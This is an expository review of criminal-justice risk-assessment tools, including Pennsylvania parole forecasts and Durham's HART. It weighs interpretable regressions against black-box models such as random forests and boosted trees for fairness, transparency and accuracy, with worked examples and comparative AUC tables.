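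The method needs a clear starting date and Pennsylvania didn't have one, though four different dates gave similar results. When Berk replaced the straight-line trend over time with a curved one, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out chance. Another reform around that time could have caused the drop, though Berk knew of none. It is also odd that arrests fell this much when the board's decisions had hardly changed. Berk takes that worry seriously and replies that the data on decisions came from the phase-in, while the data on arrests covered a longer period in which members may have learned to use the forecasts.

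If the forecasts did reduce crime, the study supports giving parole boards better forecasts, but it doesn't show whether those forecasts had to come from a black box. It compared hearings where the board had a random forest's forecasts with hearings where it did not, and no third group had forecasts from a well-made regression.

Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* reports that the board stopped using the tool in late 2019, after an analysis by the state's Department of Corrections raised concerns about racial bias. Berk replied that the department had misread the results, and that black and white parolees had been rearrested at comparable rates, as they should be if the tool was working properly. Comparable rearrest rates among people the board released would not show whether the forest had wrongly rated more black prisoners as dangerous, the kind of disparity that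 ProPublica found in COMPAS.

### Durham's custody forecasts

In mid-2016 Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes it as the world's first AI tool for helping police make custody decisions. Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist who had published with Berk, developed HART with the force, building it from about 104,000 custody records. It is a random forest that uses 34 facts about a suspect, mostly about past offending.

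HART classed a suspect as high risk if it predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it predicted only a less serious one, and low risk if it predicted none. Suspects rated moderate risk, but not those rated high risk, could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution by completing it.

Durham set the forest to treat some errors as worse than others. The error it most wanted to avoid was giving a low rating to a suspect who then committed a serious offence. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, puts the rate of this error at 2%. To keep the rate that low, HART had to give a high rating to many people who would not go on to commit a serious offence, and who therefore lost the chance to join Checkpoint. Urwin, who worked on the project at Durham, describes this as minimising harm, while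 the campaign group Fair Trials calls it deliberate over-estimation. Both are describing the same decision about how to weigh errors, which a force could make with any model that produces probabilities.

Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody records from 2013 that its developers had not used to build it. It put 62.8% of suspects in the right category, down from the 68.5% its developers had estimated during construction. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) reports a much larger drop for suspects who went on to commit serious offences. HART identified 52.7% of them, compared with an estimated 72.6% during construction.

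The trial compared HART's forecasts with forecasts that officers recorded themselves. Barnes's preliminary results, which Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, cover people in custody in 2016 and 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. For low forecasts, HART was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%. A random guess among HART's three categories would be right only about a third of the time, so Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* is unfair to dismiss 53.8% as no better than flipping a coin. A tougher test would compare HART with putting everyone in the most common category, but neither Thompson nor Fair Trials gives that figure. A gain of 1.6 percentage points is small for a tool with more than 4.2 million decision points. Oswald and colleagues concede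 that even if Durham published them all, understanding the model would take a huge amount of time and effort.

Critics also objected to HART's inputs, which included postcodes and neighbourhood profiles that Durham bought from the data company Experian. Two of the profiles were labelled "Asian Heritage" and "Low Income Workers". If police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they make more arrests there, and a model that learns from those arrests will rate the same postcodes as even riskier. The force later altered HART because of concerns that it disadvantaged people from poorer areas, according to the press report *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. A regression could have used the same inputs and been just as unfair, but it would have shown the weight given to each profile.

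The force says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because constantly updating the model and meeting legal and ethical standards took too many resources. However, the figures that Fair Trials obtained run to 2021 and cover 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people.

### Are judges black boxes too?

Defenders of complex models point out that the alternative is often a person, whose reasoning nobody can inspect either. A judge cannot list the weights she gives to age and criminal record. She may be tired or react to a defendant's demeanour, both of which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count as noise in human predictions. Her written reasons may be a simplified story she put together after deciding, which is what Rudin dislikes about post hoc explanations. Barnes makes a similar point about custody officers, who each develop private rules and weigh the same facts differently, while HART applied one set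 of rules to everyone.

People also make harmful mistakes. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, used machine learning to estimate the harm from parole decisions in New York that were not based on risk, and they note that boards can hold prisoners who could safely go home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions and found that gradient-boosted trees chose whom to release better than judges did. Supporters of black-box models argue that if society accepts opaque human decisions with errors like these, it is a double standard to reject a more accurate algorithm because it is opaque. Oswald and colleagues likewise warn against holding algorithms to an ideal that nobody meets in practice. A random forest is also easier to test than a judge, because an auditor can change one fact in a file and run the model again.

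The failings of judges are a good reason to use risk scores, but a weak reason to choose a black box over a logistic regression. A logistic regression also applies the same rules to everyone, and an auditor can rerun it just as easily. Once a readable score is available, the fair comparison is between that score and the black box.

The comparison with judges also leaves out a defendant's ability to challenge a bad decision. A judge gives reasons in public, and even if they don't fully describe her thinking, the defence can dispute them and a higher court can overturn the decision if they are poor. Since the judge still makes the final decision, a black box adds a hidden step before her own hidden reasoning rather than replacing it. A flaw in a score also affects everyone who is scored, while a judge's quirks affect only the cases in her own court.

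### Can a simple score be less fair?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under certain conditions, a simple score is both less accurate and less fair than a more complex one. The result matters because many people accept a less accurate score in the belief that a simple one will be fairer.

They imagine an authority that ranks people and accepts those at the top, as a court might rank defendants for release. Each person has a true value, here the chance of staying out of trouble. The population consists of an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. The theorem assumes that

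- two people with the same recorded facts have the same true value, whichever group they belong to
- the higher the true value, the larger the ratio of A members to D members, at every level
- different sets of people never have exactly the same average value by coincidence

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a score simple if it ignores some of the facts and gives people who differ only on those facts their average value, as short decision trees do. They measure efficiency by the average true value of the people accepted, and equity by the share of those people who come from group D.

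Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group.

| Recorded facts | Chance of staying out of trouble | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convictions, has a job | 90% | 50 | 15 |
| No convictions, no job | 60% | 20 | 15 |
| Convictions, has a job | 50% | 15 | 20 |
| Convictions, no job | 30% | 15 | 50 |

Suppose a court scores people only on their convictions. The 100 people with no convictions all get the same score, a 79.5% chance of staying out of trouble, and 30 of them belong to group D. If the court can release 50 people and picks them at random from these 100, on average 15 will be from group D and 39.8 will stay out of trouble. If the court instead first releases the 15 members of group D who have a job and no convictions, then picks the other 35 at random from the rest of the 100, on average about 21 will be from group D and 40.7 will stay out of trouble. The new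 rule is more complex, more efficient and more equitable. The proof shows that some improvement of this kind is always possible.

A second result is that leaving information out of a score can give a court a reason to discriminate. In the example, knowing a person's group doesn't help a court that knows about both convictions and jobs, but it does help one that knows only about convictions. Among people with no convictions, members of group A have an average chance of 81.4% and members of group D 75%, because fewer people in group D have jobs. Ranking group D lower would therefore make the simple score more accurate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment on American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers were using race to guess who had a record.

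The theorem supports black boxes less than it first appears to. The improved rule moved only members of group D to the front, so it had to use group membership, which a court may be barred from using if the groups are races. Adding only jobs to the score doesn't have the same effect. If the court released the 65 people who have a job and no convictions, 90% of them would stay out of trouble, but only 23% would come from group D, compared with 30% under the simple score. By the theorem, some complex score beats the simple one on both measures, but the most accurate score may not.

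Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result also rests on assumptions that can fail. It assumes that the disadvantaged group, D, makes up a smaller share of people at each higher level of true value. They give a counterexample in which D has the lower average but is over-represented at the very top, and there a simple score cannot be improved. The result also assumes that group membership adds no predictive information once the other facts about a person are known. That is wrong for gender, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that scores which treat women like men overpredict women's reoffending.

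Most importantly, the theorem doesn't cover logistic regression, which can give almost everyone a different score rather than grouping people and giving each group its average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to weighted sums. They also note that machine-learning methods simplify too, for instance when an algorithm stops splitting a tree because too few people are left in a branch. The theorem compares a simple score with the true values, which a random forest can only estimate. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that in practice the trade-off between fairness and interpretability is complex and depends on the data.

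Regulators might get the benefits of a complex model without trusting it blindly. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a company's algorithm. It shows that requiring a fully transparent model is inefficient if the company's aims are close enough to the regulator's and the best possible model is complex enough. In that case, the regulator does better to allow the complex model and audit it for the specific harm of concern, such as racial disparities or too many false positives. General-purpose explanations work less well because they describe the algorithm's average behaviour. Data on consumer lending supported the theory. For risk scores, the second condition is disputed, since Rudin argues that the best model of reoffending is not very complex.

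## The objection that coefficients explain less than they seem to

Rudin and Berk disagree about whether a readable formula is worth a loss of accuracy, but both assume that people can read a logistic regression. Other critics argue that coefficients are easy to misread, and that the choice between a regression and a random forest distracts from whether defendants can challenge a score, how courts use it, and whether courts should score people at all.

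### A coefficient that changes sign

Take 1,000 invented people whom a court released, sorted by two facts about their past.

| Earlier arrests | Any conviction | People | Had a new arrest | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | No | 420 | 140 | 33% |
| Few | Yes | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Many | No | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Many | Yes | 420 | 252 | 60% |

Of the people with a conviction, 54% had a new arrest, compared with 40% of the people without one. A regression on convictions alone therefore gives them a coefficient of +0.55. If the analyst adds arrests, the best-fitting formula is

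log-odds = −0.69 + 1.79 × many arrests − 0.69 × any conviction

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A conviction now lowers the score.

Both formulas describe the same people correctly. The first compares everyone who has a conviction with everyone who doesn't, and most people with a conviction also have many arrests. The second compares people with similar arrest records, and among them, those with a conviction were rearrested less often. One possible reason is that police patrol some neighbourhoods so heavily that residents are often arrested without being convicted, and the same patrols arrest them again later.

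In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) gives a medical example. Vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A coefficient is supposed to show the effect of one input with the others held fixed. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, call this reading unrealistic when inputs move together, as arrests and convictions do. It would apply to a man with many arrests if an appeal court overturned his only conviction and the arrests stayed on file. His predicted risk would rise from 60% to 75%, though nobody would think the ruling had made him more dangerous.

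Salih and Wang go too far when they add that a regression can't explain an individual prediction. Multiplying each coefficient by the person's value for that variable shows exactly how much the variable contributes to the total.

### Predictors and causes

A coefficient can also be stable without measuring a causal effect. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, describe a case in which intensive policing produces both more rearrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest and gets a positive coefficient, but a course that changed people's attitudes would not reduce arrests while the policing continued. Conversely, if nearly everyone who comes before the courts grew up poor, poverty can't be used to tell them apart, so its coefficient will be near zero however much crime it causes.

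These mistakes matter because agencies use most risk tools to choose treatment as well as to forecast. A probation officer who reads the coefficients as a list of causes may send people to the wrong programme. Barabas and colleagues want agencies to find out what works by experiment, and cite a randomised trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision of low-risk offenders prevented more crime than intensive supervision. They say that random forests and interpretable machine learning also fail to identify causes, so their objection doesn't support using black boxes instead.

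### How a neutral input stands in for race or poverty

Suppose two 28-year-old men each commit 20 minor offences. Police in the first man's neighbourhood detect one offence in ten and police in the second man's detect one in five, so the first has two convictions and the second has four. The invented formula from the first section gives them risks of 38% and 48%. The formula doesn't include neighbourhood, income or race, but if the second neighbourhood is poorer or has more black residents, the conviction count brings part of that difference into the score. Comparing the forecasts with later arrests may not expose the problem, because the second man is more likely to be arrested again if the policing stays the same.

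Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give ZIP code and age as examples of inputs that seem innocuous but correlate with protected traits. Some tools, such as the published calculator OxRec, include neighbourhood deprivation and income directly. Removing such an input may not help much, because when an analyst refits the regression without it, the weights on arrests and age shift to make up for some of the lost information, as the coefficient on convictions did in the example above. For the same reason, a small weight on income doesn't prove that poverty hardly affects the score. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson warns that algorithmic prediction can perpetuate inequality while looking objective, and a short list of neutral-sounding factors may look even more objective.

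In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), a commentary on the attempt by Rudin's team to reconstruct COMPAS, Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She cites studies of a health-insurance algorithm and of face-analysis software in which simple statistics were enough to reveal obvious unfairness.

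Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a readable model often makes bias much easier to find. They suspect that ProPublica investigated COMPAS because its secret formula might have contained something related to race besides age and criminal history. But they concede that age and criminal history are also "unavoidably related to race". A published formula would show which inputs COMPAS uses, but not how much of the racial difference in those inputs comes from policing.

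### How many inputs can a person follow?

Lipton distinguishes three properties that people run together when they call a model interpretable:

- simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through it in a reasonable time
- decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has a meaning of its own
- algorithmic transparency: analysts understand how the fitting procedure behaves, for example that it will settle on a single best answer

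The PSA's table of points is short enough to take in whole. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, is too long for that, although it has the other two properties. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression with 43 inputs, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at the start of offending, and 23 can change, such as level of education. A reader with the formula and a calculator could add up all 43 terms and say what each one measures. But 43 inputs form 903 pairs, and a correlation within any pair can affect the coefficients, so hardly anyone could predict how the formula would change if the agency dropped one input. Lipton concludes that a regression with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

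Researchers haven't agreed on a limit to the number of inputs. Zeng and colleagues stopped at eight, while the violence score in COMPAS uses up to 26. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ties the limit to the mental effort of tracing a prediction, which depends on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that a linear model's weights describe it completely, but that it may still be almost a black box to a non-expert. A judge who doesn't know that a coefficient of 0.20 multiplies the odds by 1.22 will learn little from seeing it, a difficulty that a table of points avoids.

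Points scores can do worse than ordinary regression on algorithmic transparency. When Singh and Castillo ran SLIM on Catalan prison records, it could not prove within four hours that it had found the best score, and equally good scores had very different coefficients. Rudin and colleagues argue that only the complexity of the finished model matters, not that of the search that produced it. They are right when a defendant wants to check a score, but a simple finished model doesn't explain why the agency chose these weights over others that predict equally well.

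### A simple formula can still be secret

According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe has described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. They ask why the company went to court to protect something so ordinary. Northpointe also says every agency using COMPAS has full access to the scoring process. The people who are scored do not have that access, and a presentence report in Wisconsin warns that the company treats the weights as proprietary. By 2020, Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

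Government agencies can keep scoring rules secret, just as companies do. Catalonia's Department of Justice operates RisCanvi, and Singh and Castillo say that prisoners and the staff who assess them typically cannot see the scoring rule behind such a tool. Barabas and colleagues report that defendants in the United States receive their final scores but usually have no right to see the calculations or the input data. An agency could also publish a random forest in full, and it would still be hard to read. A court that wants a score to be both readable and public therefore has to require both.

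### Audits, local tests and reasons

Some critics would regulate how agencies test and use a score, rather than its mathematical form. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* sets out ten requirements, most of them unmet, that jurisdictions should address before they continue using the tools. They cover validity, bias, transparency, accountability and how people use the scores. Local validation is a common demand because a score can lose accuracy when it is used in a new place. Wang and colleagues found this with models from Florida and Kentucky and concluded that agencies should fit scores to local data and update them.

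Auditors can find serious faults in a risk score without reading its coefficients. Singh and Castillo report that outside auditors found RisCanvi missed many reoffenders and had different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners. Such an audit needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it would work equally well on a black box. The auditors even recommended replacing the regression with gradient-boosted trees.

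But auditors find only what they look for. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) notes that vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. He is more concerned about missing protections for individuals, such as explanations and appeals. An audit of error rates across thousands of prisoners won't show that a clerk entered the wrong age for one of them.

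*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* argues that a public formula is not enough. Chouldechova would also examine the judge's decision, for which "there is no decision-making equation" to publish. Kentucky's experience with the PSA, a readable and public score, supports her argument, because the table of points could not have shown how judges would apply it. A study that Wang and colleagues discuss found that using the PSA seemed to widen the racial gap in pretrial release. Within any one county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in different counties applied the score differently, and white defendants gained more overall.

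Singh and Castillo cite press reports of cases in Catalonia in which staff lowered a prisoner's high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors quoted the original score when opposing release. Such a prisoner needs the court to explain how much weight it gave each assessment. Lipton sets a useful standard for these explanations, which should make claims that could turn out to be false and offer a way to change the decision if they do.

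### Rejecting individual risk scores

Some organisations would not accept any formula. Human Rights Watch (2017) sees no role for profile-based risk tools in pretrial decisions. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights urges courts to end money bail, release most accused people without using such tools, and detain someone only as a last resort, after a thorough adversarial hearing. More than 100 organisations signed its statement of concerns, according to the press release *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk scores as a way to empty jails, but later withdrew its support and admitted it had not fully appreciated the objections.

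Their main argument starts from the presumption of innocence. An accused person has not been convicted, and a high score can put him in jail because of what other people with similar records did. Narayanan presents the philosophical version without endorsing it. In that version, locking people up to prevent future crimes arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents who could still choose to obey the law.

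The objectors also distrust the data and the results. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, 2019) announced a statement by 27 researchers who think technical flaws undermine the scores' accuracy and validity. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) argues that the scores leave officials plenty of room for discretion and are a poor way to challenge mass incarceration. Detention can itself cause crime. Barabas and colleagues cite evidence that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases later reoffending. A score then attributes to the defendant a risk that the court's own decision partly determines. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) would put the burden of proof on developers, treating such uses of prediction as illegitimate unless the developer can show how the tool avoids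 the recurring flaws the paper identifies.

Supporters of risk scores reply that judges without a score still make forecasts, and Rudin and colleagues consider those forecasts more biased than a formula and harder to correct. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which supported the development of pretrial scores, said it shared the Leadership Conference's aims of limited detention and transparency but still considered the scores valuable for reducing unjust detention.

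This reply answers the charge of bias better than the objection from innocence, since a person detained on a more accurate forecast is still not being punished for a past crime. But the Leadership Conference would itself allow detention after a hearing, where the judge would often have to estimate the danger somehow. The objection is also weaker for parole, where the person has already been convicted. Spanish law requires a report on a prisoner's probable future behaviour as release approaches. At either stage, the objection applies equally to a logistic regression and a random forest, so it can't help an agency choose between them.

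### What a defendant needs to follow

Defenders of interpretable models can accept most of what the critics say about coefficients, because a defendant can check a score by following the calculation, whether or not convictions cause crime. Suppose an appeal court overturns a man's conviction and his predicted risk rises from 60% to 75% as a result. He can work this out from the formula, and his lawyer can tell the judge that it penalises him for clearing his name. A random forest could behave the same way, but he would have to run the model again to find out.

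Analysts can also prevent some of the confusion by using fewer inputs. Correlated inputs are less likely to distort one another's weights in a score with five inputs than in one with 43. Singh and Castillo go further by coding every input so that a higher value means more risk and allowing no negative weights. Progress in rehabilitation can therefore never raise a prisoner's score.

If the analyst in the example required the coefficient on convictions to be zero or more, the best fit would set it to zero. Everyone with many arrests would have a predicted risk of 62% and everyone else 31%, and overturning a conviction would change nothing. The score would be less accurate, and would no longer separate the group with a 75% rate from the group with a 60% rate. The constraint also wouldn't make the remaining coefficient a causal effect. Singh and Castillo themselves think that prisons should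 choose rehabilitation programmes using models designed to find out what reduces reoffending.

One of Rudin's main reasons for wanting a readable formula is that judges can adjust a score for facts it leaves out, but the defence is weaker when they do. Suppose the score uses only convictions and puts a defendant at 54%, and the judge sees from the file that he also has many arrests. In the example, people with many arrests have nearly twice the average odds of a new arrest. If the judge raises the defendant's odds by that amount, his risk becomes 69%. The true rate for people like him is 60%. The judge's estimate is too high because the coefficient on convictions already includes part of the effect of arrests. Rudin and colleagues suggest that courts could allow judges to adjust scores only downwards, for mitigating facts. This would prevent that mistake, but a judge could still count a mitigating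 fact twice.

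## Whether black boxes predict better on the same criminal records

Berk expects complex models to forecast reoffending better than regressions, sometimes by a lot, while Rudin expects the two to predict about equally well. Researchers have compared them on the records of hundreds of thousands of people, and the published results look contradictory. Machine learning predicts clearly better than the older method in some studies and no better in others, mainly because the older method differs from study to study. It may be a logistic regression fitted to the same records or a tool that an agency adopted decades ago.

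Suppose a state uses a risk score whose weights come from another state's 1990s records, and the score has an AUC of 0.65. Analysts fit two models to the state's own recent records. A logistic regression gets 0.72 and a random forest gets 0.73. The random forest improves on the old score by 0.08, but 0.07 of that is a refitting gain, which comes from the new records and new weights and which the state could also get from the logistic regression. The remaining 0.01 is a complexity gain, and only a complexity gain is a reason to prefer a black box.

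### Comparisons with a refitted regression

Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013) compared eleven kinds of model in *Which method predicts recidivism best?*. They fitted the models to the records of 10,000 Dutch adults found guilty in 2005 and tested them on another 10,000. The outcome was a new conviction within four years, which 38% of the people had. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.776, a neural network 0.773, and adaptive boosting, which builds trees in sequence and concentrates on the cases that earlier trees got wrong, 0.765. For new violent convictions among people with a violent offence, boosting had an AUC of 0.740 and logistic regression 0.739.

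The regression did this well partly because of how the analysts prepared its inputs. They used the logarithm of the number of previous convictions, so that the step from one conviction to two counts for more than the step from eight to nine. They added the square of age to allow for a nonlinear effect, and a measure of how frequently a person was convicted over their criminal career. Tollenaar and van der Heijden conclude that searching for intricate patterns adds nothing after this kind of preparation. Rudin also limits her claim to data prepared in this way.

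The Dutch test was only a partial trial of black boxes, though. The model for general reoffending had just seven inputs because probation officers needed to score people quickly. That left few combinations for a complex model to use. None of the eleven methods was a random forest, the method Berk recommends.

Results for sexual offences were much more erratic. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.613, compared with 0.673 for the neural network and 0.725 for linear discriminant analysis, an older method that also produces a weighted sum. But only about 17 people in the test group reoffended, so luck could explain much of the differences.

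Zeng and colleagues had a larger American sample of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 states in 1994. They compared nine methods on six outcomes and tested each model on a third of the people. For any arrest within three years, which 59% of the people had, random forests, boosted trees and a regression all had AUCs of 0.73, and a SLIM points score with at most eight inputs had 0.72. For arrests for drugs, general violence and domestic violence, the best black box's AUC was at most 0.01 higher than the regression's. For sexual violence, the regression's AUC was 0.02 higher.

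Arrests for murder or manslaughter were harder to predict. Only 0.7% of the sample had one, so the test group included only about 80 such people. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.70 and the regression 0.68, while SLIM's short points score did considerably worse at 0.62. The random forest had 0.50, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues report that some methods were hard to tune for such rare outcomes, and a specialist might have made the random forest more accurate.

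Berk could also object that Zeng and colleagues turned every input into a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone had five or more prior arrests. This discards detail that a black box might use. When they used the original numbers instead, the results for most methods barely changed, but a black-box support vector machine with curved boundaries improved by 7.7% at predicting fatal violence.

Even with a larger sample, black boxes do not reliably predict better. *Isolating modeling effects in offender risk assessment* (Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 297,600 people in Washington State. The best model of each type had an AUC between 0.732 and 0.762, depending on the outcome. Random forests and neural networks gave some improvements, but the regressions performed comparably and often better.

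Duwe and Kim (2017), in *Out With the Old and in With the New?*, are more favourable to machine learning. They tested 12 algorithms on people released from Minnesota prisons, in ten scenarios with different outcomes and sample sizes, and the newer algorithms generally predicted better. In a review of earlier work, Ghasemi, Anvari and colleagues (2020), *The Application of Machine Learning to a General Risk–Need Assessment Instrument*, give the study's AUCs for any reoffending as 0.781 for random forests and 0.777 for LogitBoost, a boosting method. Yet Duwe and Kim call the gap between the best and worst algorithms relatively modest, and none of the 12 came first in all ten scenarios. LogitBoost performed best overall in Minnesota but was close to the bottom in the Dutch study, with an AUC of 0.710. An agency therefore can't assume that the best algorithm in a published study will also be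 the best on its own records.

Etzler, Pargent and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Risk Assessment*, followed 511 men convicted of sexual offences in Austria for an average of 8.2 years. A random forest using ratings from two established tools for this group, Static-99 and Stable-2007, predicted no better than logistic regression using the same ratings. The researchers also found no robust sign of curved effects that a regression would miss. This is weak evidence against random forests, because 511 people are too few to reveal subtle patterns, but it does suggest that clinics with small samples have little to gain from using a random forest.

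### Kentucky and Georgia

The most convincing evidence that more complex models predict better comes from Kentucky. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, fitted the same kinds of model to data on 1,954 defendants in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years. In Broward, no method was consistently best. For any new charge within two years, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.670 and a random forest 0.658, but the AUCs varied by more than this difference across parts of the test data.

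In Kentucky, where only charges that led to a conviction counted, XGBoost (a widely used version of gradient boosting) predicted all 12 outcomes better than the regression. Its AUC was higher by 0.014 to 0.021 over two years and by 0.013 to 0.031 over six months. For any new conviction within two years, the AUC varied by only 0.003 or 0.004 between parts of the data, so a lead of 0.014 is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe all of the methods as performing similarly, which is reasonable given how small the gaps are, but XGBoost probably does have a small real advantage because it did better on every outcome.

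The gap was larger in Georgia. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) analysed data on 25,835 people on parole there, which the National Institute of Justice had released for a forecasting contest. Within three years, 58% had committed a new crime. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.81 and classified 74% of the test group correctly. The lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops weak inputs by shrinking their weights to zero, had an AUC of 0.77 and classified 71% correctly.

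All four models that beat the lasso combined many decision trees. Complexity alone was not enough, since a support vector machine only tied with the lasso at 0.77 and a neural network scored 0.76.

The lasso might also have closed part of the gap if its inputs had been better prepared. Ingram and colleagues coded ranked categories as 0, 1, 2 and so on, which makes a regression treat every step as equally important. A tree can split the categories wherever the risk changes. They also describe no added terms for curves, such as the Dutch analysts' squared age, or for combinations of inputs.

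The study is also less relevant to release decisions than its title suggests. The two most important inputs in its decision tree were the share of days a person was employed while on parole and the number of jobs held per year on parole. A parole board cannot know these facts when it decides whether to release someone, though a parole officer might know them some months into supervision.

The table shows the main results. Where researchers fitted two logistic regressions, it gives the better one. A positive difference means that the black box predicted better.

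| Study | People | Outcome | Regression AUC | Best black-box AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tollenaar and van der Heijden | 20,000, Netherlands | Any new conviction, 4 years | 0.776 | 0.773 (neural network) | −0.003 |
| Tollenaar and van der Heijden | 20,000, Netherlands | Violent conviction, 4 years | 0.739 | 0.740 (boosted trees) | 0.001 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 33,796, 15 US states | Any arrest, 3 years | 0.73 | 0.73 (boosted trees, random forest) | 0.00 |
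| Zeng and colleagues | 33,796, 15 US states | Arrest for fatal violence, 3 years | 0.68 | 0.70 (boosted trees) | 0.02 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,954, Broward County | Any new charge, 2 years | 0.670 | 0.658 (random forest) | −0.012 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 250,000, Kentucky | Any new conviction, 2 years | 0.745 | 0.759 (boosted trees) | 0.014 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 250,000, Kentucky | Felony conviction, 6 months | 0.800 | 0.831 (boosted trees) | 0.031 |
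| Ingram and colleagues | 25,835, Georgia | New crime, 3 years | 0.77 | 0.81 (boosted trees) | 0.04 |

### Which model counts as interpretable

A tie between a black box and a regression helps defendants only if they can read the regression. Wang and colleagues actually class their logistic regressions as non-interpretable, because the Kentucky versions kept too many of the more than 30 available inputs. They tested four other kinds of model that they do consider interpretable. These are the AUCs for any new conviction in Kentucky within two years:

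| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | 0.748 |
| Single decision tree | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression | 0.745 |
| PSA | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.708 |

The explainable boosting machine, which has a separate curve for each input, comes within 0.008 of XGBoost. Across all 12 Kentucky outcomes, the best interpretable model was between 0.004 and 0.015 behind. A court willing to read a set of curves would therefore lose little accuracy.

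Not all of these models are easy to read, however. Additive stumps is a regression on yes-or-no thresholds, and the Kentucky version has 28 of them, based on 14 inputs. The single decision tree could be up to ten questions deep, which allows as many as 1,024 groups. A defendant could follow one path through a tree that size, but the full tree would be too large for anyone to take in.

RiskSLIM produced a much shorter model for Kentucky, which gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five (counting only arrests that led to a conviction). The four possible totals correspond to predicted risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The model ignores age, so it gives a 20-year-old with two prior arrests the same risk as a 60-year-old with two. It was 0.051 behind XGBoost, and RiskSLIM's models for the other 11 outcomes were between 0.027 and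 0.069 behind.

Points scores can probably do better than they did in Wang and colleagues' tests, which gave RiskSLIM a shortlist of inputs already chosen by another method and limited each search to 1,000 seconds. In the 15-state data, SLIM lost only about 0.01 on most outcomes with up to eight inputs. Zeng and colleagues also found that other methods lost accuracy when they were limited to that few inputs, and that regressions with few inputs lost their good calibration. The claim that interpretable models match black boxes is therefore well supported for regressions and additive curves, but the evidence is mixed for scores that fit on an index card.

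### Comparisons with tools already in use

Black boxes look better when researchers compare them with existing tools, many of which are Burgess-style sums that give every risk factor one point. Ghasemi and colleagues describe a study by Duwe and Kim (2016) of about 40,000 people released from prison in Minnesota, in which machine-learning models outperformed the Burgess method. That is good evidence against weighting every risk factor equally, but a regression can also give the factors different weights.

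Ghasemi and colleagues studied the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), one of the most widely used risk tools. An assessor interviews the person and answers 43 yes-or-no items about criminal history, work, family, friends, drug use and attitudes, each of which can add one point to the score. They fitted decision trees, random forests and support vector machines to the 43 items, using nearly 100,000 assessments from Ontario with an average follow-up of about three years for most people. Overall, these models' AUCs and accuracy were comparable to those of the simple sum. This is a surprisingly good result for Burgess's method, since the black boxes could weight the items differently and fit patterns among them.

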